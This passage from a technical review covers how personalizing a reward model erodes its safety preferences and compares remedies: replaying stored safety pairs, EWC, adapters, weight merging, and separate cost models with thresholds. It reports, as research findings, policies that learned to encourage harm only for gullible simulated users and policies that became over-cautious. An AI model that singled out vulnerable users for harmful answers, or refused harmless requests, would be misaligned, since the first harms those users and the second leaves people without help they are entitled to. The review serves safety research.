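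Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 provides some evidence from a reward model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained it on 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons, and that the helpfulness data especially improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Like Bai and colleagues, Meta mixed the two kinds of data in initial training rather than replaying safety data during personalization.

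### Which pairs to store, and how many

The stored set should cover the same kinds of pairs as the before-and-after test described earlier. But the test needs different pairs, because a reward model could memorize the stored pairs while losing the preferences they represent.

Some of the stored pairs should come from the user's domain, where the politeness training did the most damage. A set with only pairs about bomb-making and burglary would probably miss the most likely errors.

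The safe answers should vary in style as well. Pairing a safe answer that offers general information with a harmful one that gives usable instructions teaches the model to avoid harm without teaching it to reward curt refusals. If all the safe answers are long and cautious, replay may instead teach the model to prefer length and caution, which would work against a user who likes brief answers.

Judging by GR-SAP's results with corrected mistakes, hard cases should get extra space in the replay data. In a reward model, these are the pairs with the smallest or negative original margins. The β term already concentrates on them, but the α term does not, and the developer should leave the α term out for pairs that the original model ranked wrongly.

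For policies, replaying a fairly small set of stored examples has often been enough. When a tenth of the user's data was harmful, *Unforgotten Safety* reports harmful compliance of 3.5% with 50 stored examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. SafeAnchor's score rose only from 83.1 to 85.4 when its safety set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, although it also used that set for purposes other than replay. *COPR* (2023), a method for training policies on a series of preference datasets, stores 1% of the earlier data.

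Larger sets of safety data can make a policy too cautious. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a policy trained with 2,000 added safety examples gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of a set of test questions. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that adding more safety data made policies "over safe" without making them consistently safer.

GR-SAP even found more harmful answers with more safety data. When the share of safety data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after mathematics training. Fang and colleagues suggest that so much added data introduces noise. Alternatively, they may have run short of hard cases, which made up less than 10% of what the policy generated, and filled the larger share mostly with easy ones.

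These percentages don't apply to personalization, where one user may supply only 50 pairs. Five percent of 50 is two or three safety pairs, far too few to cover several kinds of harm. A developer could store a few hundred pairs regardless of how many the user provides, since β and α control the stored pairs' influence separately from their number. This would take more computation. With 500 stored pairs and 50 from the user, one pass through everything takes eleven times as long as a pass through the user's pairs alone, and a service that tunes a model for each user would repeat this every time. Sampling a few stored pairs for each training step would reduce the computation.

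### When the user's labels contradict the stored pairs

Sometimes a user prefers the harmful answer in a pair much like a stored one. Suppose the reward model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart and gives both the same margin m. If a share c of the user's pairs favors the harmful answer and the rest have nothing to do with safety, the relevant loss without distillation is

c · [−log σ(−m)] + β · [−log σ(m)].

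This is lowest at m = log(β/c). With β = 1, the margin is 2.3 if 10% of the user's labels favor harm and 1.2 if 30% do. The reward model still scores the safe answer higher, but it is less confident the more often the user disagrees.

Pooling all the pairs into one dataset gives a much worse result. With 5,000 user pairs and 500 stored ones, a 10% conflict rate means 500 labels on each side, so the margin is zero. At 30%, 1,500 labels favor the harmful response and 500 favor the safe one, so the margin falls to log(500/1,500) = −1.1. The reward model then ranks the harmful response above the safe one on these pairs, even though the developer replayed safety data throughout. Averaging the stored pairs separately, as the loss above does, prevents this by giving each stored pair ten times the weight of a user pair.

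Distillation can preserve the margin even better. With m₀ = 37.1, α = 0.01 and a 30% conflict rate, the margin settles at about 22. The drawback is that the reward model stops fitting the conflicting labels, though the developer wants this if those labels really do favor harm.

Policies trained with replay have withstood this kind of conflict. In *Unforgotten Safety*, 30% of the mathematics training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Harmful compliance was 84.8% without replay and 4.8% with it. Another method stored no safety data and instead distilled the earlier model's internal states on the *user's* examples. It did well at a 10% conflict rate but failed at 20%, where harmful compliance rose to 55.6%. Distillation seems to need safety examples when the new data contradict safety training.

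A reward model that reads a user profile might fit both the user's labels and the safety labels by learning an exception for that user. Williams and colleagues' policies learned such an exception for gullible users despite large amounts of general safety data. The developer should therefore attach the user's profile to the stored safety pairs during both training and testing.

Users are sometimes right to contradict a stored pair. A nurse may prefer exact doses where the stored pair was written for an anxious patient, and a user may reject a needless refusal. Before raising β, the developer should read the conflicting pairs and remove or rewrite any stored pair that doesn't hold for this user. Reading the pairs is less reliable for honesty, because the developer would also have to check the facts. Stored corrections can protect the beliefs they cover, but the user may be mistaken about subjects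 the developer never thought to include.

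## Do regularization, small adapters or weight merging preserve safety preferences?

Developers can limit how much personalization changes a reward model, or repair its weights afterwards, instead of replaying safety data. Most of the evidence on these methods again comes from policies rather than reward models.

### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for an old task. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back towards their old values, with stiffer springs on more important weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes out the loss, which in slightly different notation is

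L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's importance, based on the Fisher information. Developers estimate it by taking the gradient of the log-likelihood of each old example with respect to that weight, squaring it, and averaging over the examples.

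If the new data pull on a weight with constant strength g, the weight stops at a distance of g/(λF_i) from its old value. With λ and g both equal to 1, a weight with importance F_i = 10 moves by 0.1, while one with importance 0.1 moves by 10. Training on a user's preferences would therefore mostly change weights that the old task hardly used.

For reward models, this way of measuring importance has a serious flaw. The log-likelihood of a safety pair is log σ(m), where m is the pair's margin, so the importance of weight i is the average over safety pairs of

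(1 − σ(m))² · (∂m/∂θ_i)².

The first factor is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.014 at a margin of 2. It is below 10⁻³² at a margin of 37.1, the average in Puri and Prakash's original Llama reward model. EWC would therefore barely protect the model's strongest safety preferences, and would mainly protect pairs whose two responses the model scored almost equally.

Leaving out the first factor would fix this, because (∂m/∂θ_i)² measures how much a weight affects the margin regardless of how confident the model is. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method, Memory Aware Synapses, that also bases a weight's importance on how sensitive the model's output is to it.

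EWC needs safety pairs to calculate the importances, but not during personalization, so the developer of a general reward model could publish the importances and keep the pairs private. The method needs a lot of memory because it stores an old value and an importance for every weight. For a model with eight billion weights, that is 16 billion extra numbers.

*Unforgotten Safety* adapts EWC to policies, but no published study appears to have tested whether EWC preserves a reward model's safety preferences. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining only a policy's weights or only its internal states is not enough to keep it safe, so it constrains both.

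### Preserving the ability to write text

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested a penalty on reward models themselves. Training a new scalar head from random values can distort the useful internal states below it. The method, called GRM, keeps the language model's text layer, which predicts the next word, alongside the head, so that both read the same internal states. The total loss is

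L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, L_text falls as the model gives the preferred answer's text a higher probability. The internal states then have to remain useful for writing as well as for scoring.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 general preference pairs and tested them on unfamiliar data. With 40,000 pairs and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, GRM raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on familiar data and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training only a new head on a frozen network gave just 63.9% on familiar data, so freezing the network made the new preferences harder to learn.

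The table shows scores on RewardBench's safety section. It includes two simpler methods. "Required margin" makes the preferred answer win by a set amount, and "softened labels" penalizes overconfidence.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Ordinary training | Required margin | Softened labels | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 59.9% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.2% | 77.9% |
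| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 74.7% | 70.7% | 67.5% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 86.7% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

GRM helped most when data were scarce, which is encouraging for personalization. It also needs no extra data and no second reward model. But all these models started as language models that had never been trained to score answers. The results therefore show that GRM can help a reward model learn safety preferences from general data, but not whether it would help a trained reward model keep them.

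There are two reasons to doubt that it would. The first, a practical one, is that a finished reward model usually no longer has its text layer. A developer could copy one from the original language model, but preference training has since changed the internal states that this layer takes as input.

The second is that the text loss may protect the wrong internal states. In Puri and Prakash's politeness copies, the states for sound and harmful answers moved together mainly at the last token. The text loss depends on the states that predict each word of the answer, and the state at the last token predicts none of them. A reward model could therefore still write well after its safety margins collapsed.

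### A floor under the safety margin

A more direct method is to penalize safety margins that become too small. Puri and Prakash's untested "margin-floor penalty" would do this, though they propose it as an experiment rather than a safeguard and don't give a formula. One possible version is

κ · avg_stored[max(0, f − m)²],

where f is the floor, κ is the penalty's strength, and the average is over stored safety pairs. Suppose f is 20, κ is 0.01, and training on the user's pairs pushes a safety margin down with a constant strength of 0.1. The margin can fall freely from 37 to 20, and the penalty then stops it at 15, where 0.02 × (20 − 15) = 0.1.

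The floor has to depend on the reward scale, which shrank on every subject during politeness training. If the safety margins stayed near 20 while all others shrank, safety would outweigh the user's tastes more than before. If most of the stored safe answers were refusals, that could lead to over-refusal. The developer could avoid this by setting the floor to a multiple of the current spread of rewards.

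The penalty also has to apply to safety pairs. The "required margin" method in the table above enforces wider margins on the new pairs instead, and it lowered the safety score in three of four comparisons.

A reward model might stay above the floor on the stored pairs while its safety preferences eroded elsewhere. Some evidence from policies suggests that penalties can prevent harmful changes from spreading. Puri and Prakash cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a policy can learn harmful behavior in only one narrow area if a penalty keeps its outputs close to the original model's. Without the penalty, the policy tends to learn the behavior more generally, because the general version fits the data better for the same size of weight change.

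### Does staying close to the old model prevent forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends on how far a policy's outputs move from the original policy's. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

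They measure the distance on prompts from the new task, as the average of

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and tuned policies give answer y.

In their toy experiment, a small network had to label images of digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose the original network labels a picture of a 4 as "4" with probability 0.9 and as "8" with probability 0.1. Both answers are correct, so reinforcement learning doesn't push the network to change them, and the distance stays at zero. If the supervised labels use "8" for even digits, training on them might reverse the probabilities. The distance would then be 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9 ≈ 1.8, with no gain in accuracy.

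In this toy setting, the distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes, weighted by Fisher importance as in EWC, explained only 58%. For the language models, the distance explained 71%. The study did not test whether policies became more harmful.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated. Such training mostly adjusts the probabilities of answers the model was already likely to give. They also tested SimPO, which trains a policy on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers using a loss much like Bradley–Terry. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

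Ordinary reward-model training resembles SimPO in this respect. A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so it can't learn from its own. The user's pairs have fixed labels, and the loss keeps pushing each margin toward its label, however far that is from the model's original judgment. Reward models that write before they score, such as P-GenRM, may be an exception, because reinforcement learning trains them on their own text.

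Offline training can also cause little forgetting if its targets are close to what the model already does. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the toy network correct labels chosen to minimize that distance, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. But softened labels lowered the safety score in all four comparisons in the earlier table, even though they give a reward model less extreme targets. If the target is a 90% chance that the user prefers an answer, for example, the ideal margin is only log 9 ≈ 2.2.

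### Closeness on which prompts?

Luo and colleagues object that keeping a model close to its old version on a new task doesn't protect its behavior on earlier tasks. They trained vision-language models, which read both images and text, on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, one after another. The table shows average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning methods, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

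| Training | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a distance penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning causes almost no forgetting, but they are consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' claim that it causes less than supervised fine-tuning. The current-task penalty also helped somewhat in this model, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent improvement across model sizes.

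They also prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B × √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average distance per token between the old and new policies *on the old task*. If B is 1, H is 100 and D is 0.0002, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. No such guarantee follows from the distance on the new task unless the two tasks are similar.

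CPO tries to limit the distance on old tasks without storing any old data. After each task, it treats the weights that moved most as important and penalizes later changes to them. Penalizing the absolute size of the changes gave a final accuracy of 67.3%, while squaring them, as EWC does, gave 57.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the squared penalty allows many small changes that add up. Penalizing changes to the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%.

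For a personalized reward model, the old tasks include judging safety pairs, so the developer should measure distance on those pairs. It has to be a distance between rewards, because predicted probabilities can barely change when a safety margin shrinks sharply. When a margin falls from 37.1 to 3.0, the predicted probability that people prefer the safe answer falls only from nearly 100% to 95%, and the KL distance between those predictions is just 0.05.

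Luo and colleagues tested CPO only on policies and did not measure harmlessness, but it could probably be adapted to open reward models. Developers could find the weights that moved most by subtracting the original language model's weights from the reward model's. Those weights would reflect everything the reward model had learned about good answers, including style, so protecting them might also make personalization harder.

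### Do small adapters prevent the damage?

The strongest evidence for small adapters in reward models comes from robotics. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with robots that could already do a task and tuned their reward functions on a few preferences about *how* to do it. In one simulation, a robot arm had learned to close a drawer, and 200 simulated preferences favored closing it from the right. After full fine-tuning, the reward function gave high scores to only a narrow range of behavior. A robot trained on it learned to avoid the left side, but might push the table instead of closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this "catastrophic reward forgetting".

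Their method freezes the original reward function and trains a LoRA adapter. The table shows results after 200 preferences, averaged over five runs. The first number is the score on the original task, and the number in brackets is the score for the new style. Higher is better for both.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the original data mixed in | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 2,971 (−18) | 2,432 (−29) | 3,576 (−94) |
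| Pressing a button | 210 (−22) | 1,035 (−5) | 1,044 (−13) |
| Pressing a button past a wall | 393 (−18) | 952 (−7) | 1,134 (−14) |

The adapter retained the most of the original task in every case. On the drawer task it also learned the new style least well, although with 400 preferences it did better than full fine-tuning on both scores. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

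Marta and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to follow a person while staying on one side. After full fine-tuning, it succeeded in 10% of 20 trials and nearly collided with something in 20%. With the adapter, it succeeded in 65% and had near-collisions in 10%. With SURF, which creates extra training data from the existing preferences, it succeeded slightly more often (75%) but had near-collisions in 40%, a danger that the success rate alone would not show.

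Adapters have protected language reward models less well. Dong and colleagues trained only adapters, but their models' safety scores still fell by up to 10 points. In Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment, an adapter reduced the share of wrong rankings from 19.4% to 9.5%.

Adapter size doesn't explain the difference. Marta and colleagues used small reward networks with layers 256 units wide, and their rank-16 adapters had one eighth as many weights as the layers they modified. Puri and Prakash's rank-32 adapters were relatively smaller, with about one sixty-fourth as many weights as a typical square layer in the Llama model, but they still did considerable damage.

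A low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not the size of the change. In the simplest case, an adapter of rank one adds the matrix b·aᵀ to a layer just below the scalar head, where a and b are vectors. If s is the difference between the layer's inputs for the safe answer and the harmful one, the margin changes by

(w · b) × (a · s).

When a points along s, a large enough b can cancel any margin. Puri and Prakash note that Turner and colleagues produced broad misalignment in policy models with a single rank-one adapter.

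Adapters may have done better in robots because full fine-tuning worked so poorly there, with only a few hundred noisy preferences and a small network to overfit. They remain attractive for personalization because they take little storage and the developer can switch them off. But an adapter's small size doesn't guarantee that it will do little damage.

### Repairing a policy after fine-tuning

Some methods edit the weights after training. SafeLoRA removes the parts of a policy's adapter that seem to make it less safe. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) mixes a tuned adapter with a second adapter trained on safe answers, but only in layers that seem to have become unsafe.

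To find these layers, SafeMERGE needs two versions of the original policy, one before and one after alignment training. For each layer:

- V is the aligned version's weights minus the unaligned version's.
- C = V·Vᵀ/|V| projects a change onto the directions that alignment training used, where |V| is the overall size of V.
- ρ is the cosine between the adapter's change ΔW and its projection C·ΔW.

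A low ρ means fine-tuning has moved the layer in directions unrelated to alignment. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, SafeMERGE replaces the layer's adapter with a weighted average of the fine-tuned adapter and the safe one.

Djuhera and colleagues tested four policies, each fine-tuned once on school mathematics and once on medical questions. The next table shows their results averaged over all eight combinations. RESTA subtracts an unsafe model's weight changes from the whole tuned policy. "Safety data mixed in" means that safe examples were added during fine-tuning.

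| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.2% | 70.3% |
| Safety data mixed in | 12.0% | 70.3% |
| RESTA | 13.4% | 62.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 16.4% | 71.0% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9% | 71.0% |

SafeMERGE made the policies safer than they were originally, while RESTA removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. SafeLoRA's performance varied. With Llama-2 tuned on mathematics, it reduced harmful answers from 27.8% to 10.2%, while SafeMERGE reduced them to 7.5%. With Qwen-2 on the same task, SafeLoRA reduced them only from 25.3% to 22.3%, while SafeMERGE reduced them to 8.2%.

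Djuhera and colleagues don't measure over-refusal in their main comparison. This matters because the safe adapter learns from harmful requests paired with safe answers, and that kind of training made Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's policies refuse many more harmless requests.

Merging in a safe adapter takes little extra data or computation. Djuhera and colleagues trained safe adapters on between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest. The same safe adapter works for every task, and the merging can run on an ordinary processor without further training, so this method would suit a service with thousands of users.

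They also tried choosing layers by the size of their weight changes instead of the direction. In a Llama-3.1 policy, choosing by size gave 17.4% harmful answers and 42.1% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 8.8% and 78.5% when choosing by direction. Like Shenfeld and colleagues' results, this suggests that the size of a weight change poorly predicts the damage it does.

Both methods would need changes to work on a reward model. The obvious choice for V, the general reward model's weights minus those of the language model it came from, includes everything the reward model learned about good answers, such as politeness and clarity. A harmful change made while learning a user's taste for politeness might therefore look safe. Basing V on two reward models, one trained with safety pairs and one without, would isolate safety better but require another full training run.

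### Merging models instead of mixing data

A developer who wants one model to satisfy several goals can train it on mixed data, or train a separate model for each goal and merge their weights. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers used DPO to train policies from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on ten preference datasets. For merging, they trained five models, each on a different kind of preference.

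Their own merging method, RESM, splits each model's weight changes into a ranked set of directions, keeps the strongest, and reduces the overlap between models. RESM's average relative improvement on the three goals was 15.0% for Llama-3 and 3.4% for Mistral. The best data mixture, which selected examples using Wu and colleagues' conflict measure from *Hummer*, achieved 10.2% and 1.5%. Simply averaging the five models' weights improved Llama-3 by 7.4% and Mistral by almost nothing, so merging beat data mixing only when it used more elaborate methods.

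The harmlessness score combines safety on harmful requests with avoiding over-refusal, so the averages don't show an important difference between the two. Higher is better in every row of the table.

| Measure | Llama-3: original | Best mixture | RESM | Mistral: original | Best mixture | RESM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 58.8 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Honesty | 53.5 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
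| Safety on harmful requests | 91.2 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 27.0 | 50.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 80.3 |

On Llama-3, RESM's large gain in harmlessness came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. Its safety on harmful requests fell slightly, and the data mixture did better on those requests. On Mistral, RESM did better on both parts of harmlessness but slightly worse on honesty. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging resolves conflicts better, which is reasonable for overall balance but less well supported for safety alone.

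Merging also works on reward models. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that averaged the weights of several reward models to make their scores more robust. DogeRM (2024) merges a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned on a subject such as mathematics, to add expertise in that subject without new preference pairs. This is a different problem from restoring safety preferences that personalization has damaged.

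The simplest merge for a personalized reward model would be with the general model it came from. If tuning changed the weights by ΔW, the developer could use

W₀ + c·ΔW,

where W₀ is the original weights and c is between 0 and 1. With an adapter this needs no training, because the developer only has to multiply the adapter's output by c. If margins changed in proportion to c, a value of 0.5 would give Puri and Prakash's politeness copy an average safety margin of about 20, instead of 3. It would also halve the change in the user's own margins, although their rankings might survive. Real networks don't respond so evenly, so the developer would have to score the user's pairs and a set of safety pairs at several values of c and choose the best compromise.

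## Can safety be kept outside the personalized part?

Replay, penalties and adapters are all meant to protect safety preferences inside a model that keeps learning from the user. A developer can instead leave the safety judgment to a separate model that never trains on the user's data, so the user's choices can't erase it. The hard part is deciding how to combine the two models' scores.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

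The idea of training a separate reward model for safety is older than most work on personalized reward models. For *Llama 2*, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for a single model to do well on both. The separation was only partial, since the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons and the safety model's included some helpfulness comparisons.

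*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the labels as well. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank above the others for helpfulness but below them for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of the safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall ranking.

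The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. For a more harmful answer h and a less harmful answer g, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(h) − C(g)) − log σ(s_h · C(h)) − log σ(s_g · C(g)),

where s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe.

The last two terms make zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers. For a harmful answer, they add 0.05 to the loss if its cost is 3, but 2.13 if its cost is −2. Without these terms, only differences between scores would matter, as in an ordinary reward model, and a fixed limit would be meaningless.

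For the separation to work, the safety model also needs its own network or a shared one that stays frozen. In Puri and Prakash's politeness copies, the scoring head barely changed, but the layers below it changed a lot. A frozen safety head on top of those layers would have received different internal states for the same text.

### A sum or a threshold

Suppose a user who likes blunt, complete answers asks how to increase the dose of a sleeping pill that has stopped working. One answer advises against exceeding the prescribed dose and suggests calling the doctor, while the other gives a schedule for doubling the dose.

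| Answer | Personal reward | Cost | Reward minus cost | Passes a limit of zero cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor | 1 | −2 | 3 | Yes |
| Doubling schedule | 9 | 3 | 6 | No |

The dangerous schedule has the higher sum because its 8-point lead in personal reward is larger than the 5-point difference in cost. Doubling the weight on cost fixes this case, since the schedule then loses 5 to 3. But if the schedule's personal reward were 14 instead of 9, it would win again, 8 to 5. With a weight of ν on cost, the harmful answer wins whenever its lead in personal reward exceeds 5ν. No single weight is safe for every user unless personal rewards are capped. OpenAI suspects that its primary reward was similarly diluted in the GPT-4o case.

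With a threshold, the developer first rejects every answer whose cost is above zero, then picks the remaining answer with the highest personal reward. The doubling schedule is rejected however much the user would like it. If both answers are safe, the choice depends only on the user's taste. If neither passes, the system has to write more answers or decline.

A sum can give the same guarantee if the developer limits the personal reward to a fixed range. If that range is −B to B, two answers' personal rewards can differ by at most 2B, so a safety penalty larger than 2B always outweighs the difference.

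### What Safe RLHF enforces

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a threshold that every answer must meet. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limit the average cost instead:

maximize average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 98% of users get answers with a cost of −2 and the other 2% get answers with a cost of 10, the average is −1.76, which is within the limit when d is zero. Williams and colleagues' policies learned a similar pattern, encouraging harmful behavior only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A personalized system would therefore have to apply the limit to each user separately, or preferably to each answer.

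To enforce the average limit, Dai and colleagues train the policy on R − λC, raising λ when the average cost is too high and lowering it when the policy is safe enough. They compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the other's expense, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one, as judged by GPT-4.

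After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from their policy fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the policy more helpful. The constraint may not explain all of the improvement, because each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, that replaces a limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper's own method, LARA, keeps the policy frozen and balances reward against cost while the policy is being used. This could suit personalization, since a service could swap in each user's reward without retraining the policy.

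### What a strict limit costs

A threshold is only as reliable as the safety model that scores the answers. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of answers correctly, so it misclassified about one in seven.

Some of those errors let harmful answers through, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers, eight of them harmful, and the safety model independently misses each harmful one with probability 0.142. The chance that at least one gets through is

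1 − 0.858⁸ ≈ 71%.

If the user dislikes refusals, the personal reward may well pick that one. Errors on answers to the same prompt are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but a strong personal reward still tends to select answers the safety model misjudged.

The opposite error is blocking a good answer. A hospice nurse might ask for the highest safe morphine dose for a patient already taking opioids. If the safety model gives a correct, exact answer a cost of 0.5 and a vague one a cost of −1, the zero threshold that blocks the doubling schedule also blocks the exact answer. The nurse gets the vague one, no matter how much more useful the exact one is. With a weighted sum, a modest personal reward could make up the 1.5-point difference.

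Raising the limit to 1 for everyone would help the nurse, but it would also admit every harmful answer with a cost between 0 and 1. The service could instead confirm the nurse's job and set a higher limit only for verified professionals. The user's preference pairs are a poor basis for this exception, because a nurse and someone planning an overdose could both prefer answers that give exact doses.

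The developer should also keep updating the safety model, even though user data can't change it. Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 95.6% of its test answers correctly, but the second- and third-round models classified only 84.5% and 85.9% of theirs correctly, possibly because the later prompts were harder. A safety model that never changes could also become less accurate as people find new ways to provoke harmful answers.

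### Shared functions with a few personal weights

Some personalized reward models already keep most of their parameters fixed when they adapt to a user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents a user's reward as a weighted combination of shared base functions and estimates the weights from only 10 responses. In human evaluations, the personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, so a small amount of personal information can noticeably improve answers.

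Meta Reward Modeling (Cai et al., January 2026) uses two base functions, so each user has only two weights. Training starts each user from the same weights and takes one gradient step on a tenth of that user's training pairs. It then measures the error on the user's other training pairs and updates the starting weights and both base functions to reduce that error. After training, a new user's data changes only that user's two weights.

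This protects the base functions from new users, but it doesn't make them safe. The functions start from random values and learn from the original users' preference pairs. They take the internal states of a Skywork reward model as input but don't inherit its scores, so they will favor safe answers only if they learn to from those pairs.

Cai and colleagues also give extra influence to users whose choices are hard to predict. They multiply each user's loss by σ((loss − cutoff)/0.5), so a user whose loss is 1 above the cutoff gets a multiplier of 0.88, while one whose loss is 1 below it gets 0.12. This helps people with unusual tastes. But if some users are hard to predict because they prefer harmful answers, it also gives their preferences more influence on the shared functions.

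Unlike LoRe, the method also allows negative weights. If both functions rank a safety pair correctly, with margins of 6 and 2, weights of −0.5 and 1.2 give a margin of −0.6, so the weighted sum ranks the pair incorrectly.

Cai and colleagues suggest a shared safety model but haven't built one. It might need little extra computation, because their method already computes the Skywork model's internal states, and a small frozen safety head could use them too. The head would need safe and harmful labels so that a score of zero marks the boundary between the two, as in Safe RLHF.

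When Li and colleagues apply their user embeddings to a reward model, the shared and personal parts each get a term in the loss for a pair:

−α log σ(m_u) − (1 − α) log σ(m_0),

where m_u is the margin with the user's embedding, m_0 is the margin with the generic one, and α sets the balance.

In one version, the embedding serves as the scoring head. If e_0 is the generic embedding, o is the user's personal offset, and d is the difference between the two answers' internal states, then

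m_u = e_0 · d + o · d.

This reward is also the sum of a shared part and an offset, and the loss doesn't cap the offset. If the shared part favors the safe answer by 2 points and the offset favors the harmful one by 3, the harmful answer gets the higher reward.

Li and colleagues didn't test safety, but their experiment on policies shows how the two parts behave. They relabeled ten people's comparisons of summaries so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. With the generic embedding, the policy wrote long summaries, as the majority wanted. For the three who preferred shorter ones, it wrote nothing, even though the training data contained no empty summaries.

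Li and colleagues count the empty summary as a success, since it is the best possible answer for someone who always wants a shorter one. But the result is a warning for safety, because the shared part learned whatever the majority wanted and the personal part extended a harmless preference far beyond anything in the data.

### Can a crowd's choices reveal a shared safety preference?

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied when a shared part reliably favors safety. They assume that people judge a sequence of actions by adding up personal rewards and subtracting a shared penalty K for each unsafe step. If each sequence has L steps and the personal reward for each step is between −M and M, two sequences can differ by at most 2LM in total personal reward. If K exceeds 2LM, every user prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. With 10 steps and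 personal rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 20.

Lin and Brown prove that an ordinary reward model trained on unlimited data from such users also ranks every safe sequence above every unsafe one. This holds even if the data doesn't record which user made each choice or why.

The guarantee depends on everyone agreeing. The proof uses an earlier result that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of the other options that each one beats. Suppose there is one safe answer, S, and three harmful ones, U, X and Y. Sixty percent of users rank them S, U, X, Y. The other 40% dislike refusals and rank them U, X, Y, S. On average, S beats 60% of the other answers, while U beats 80%:

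S: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

U: 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

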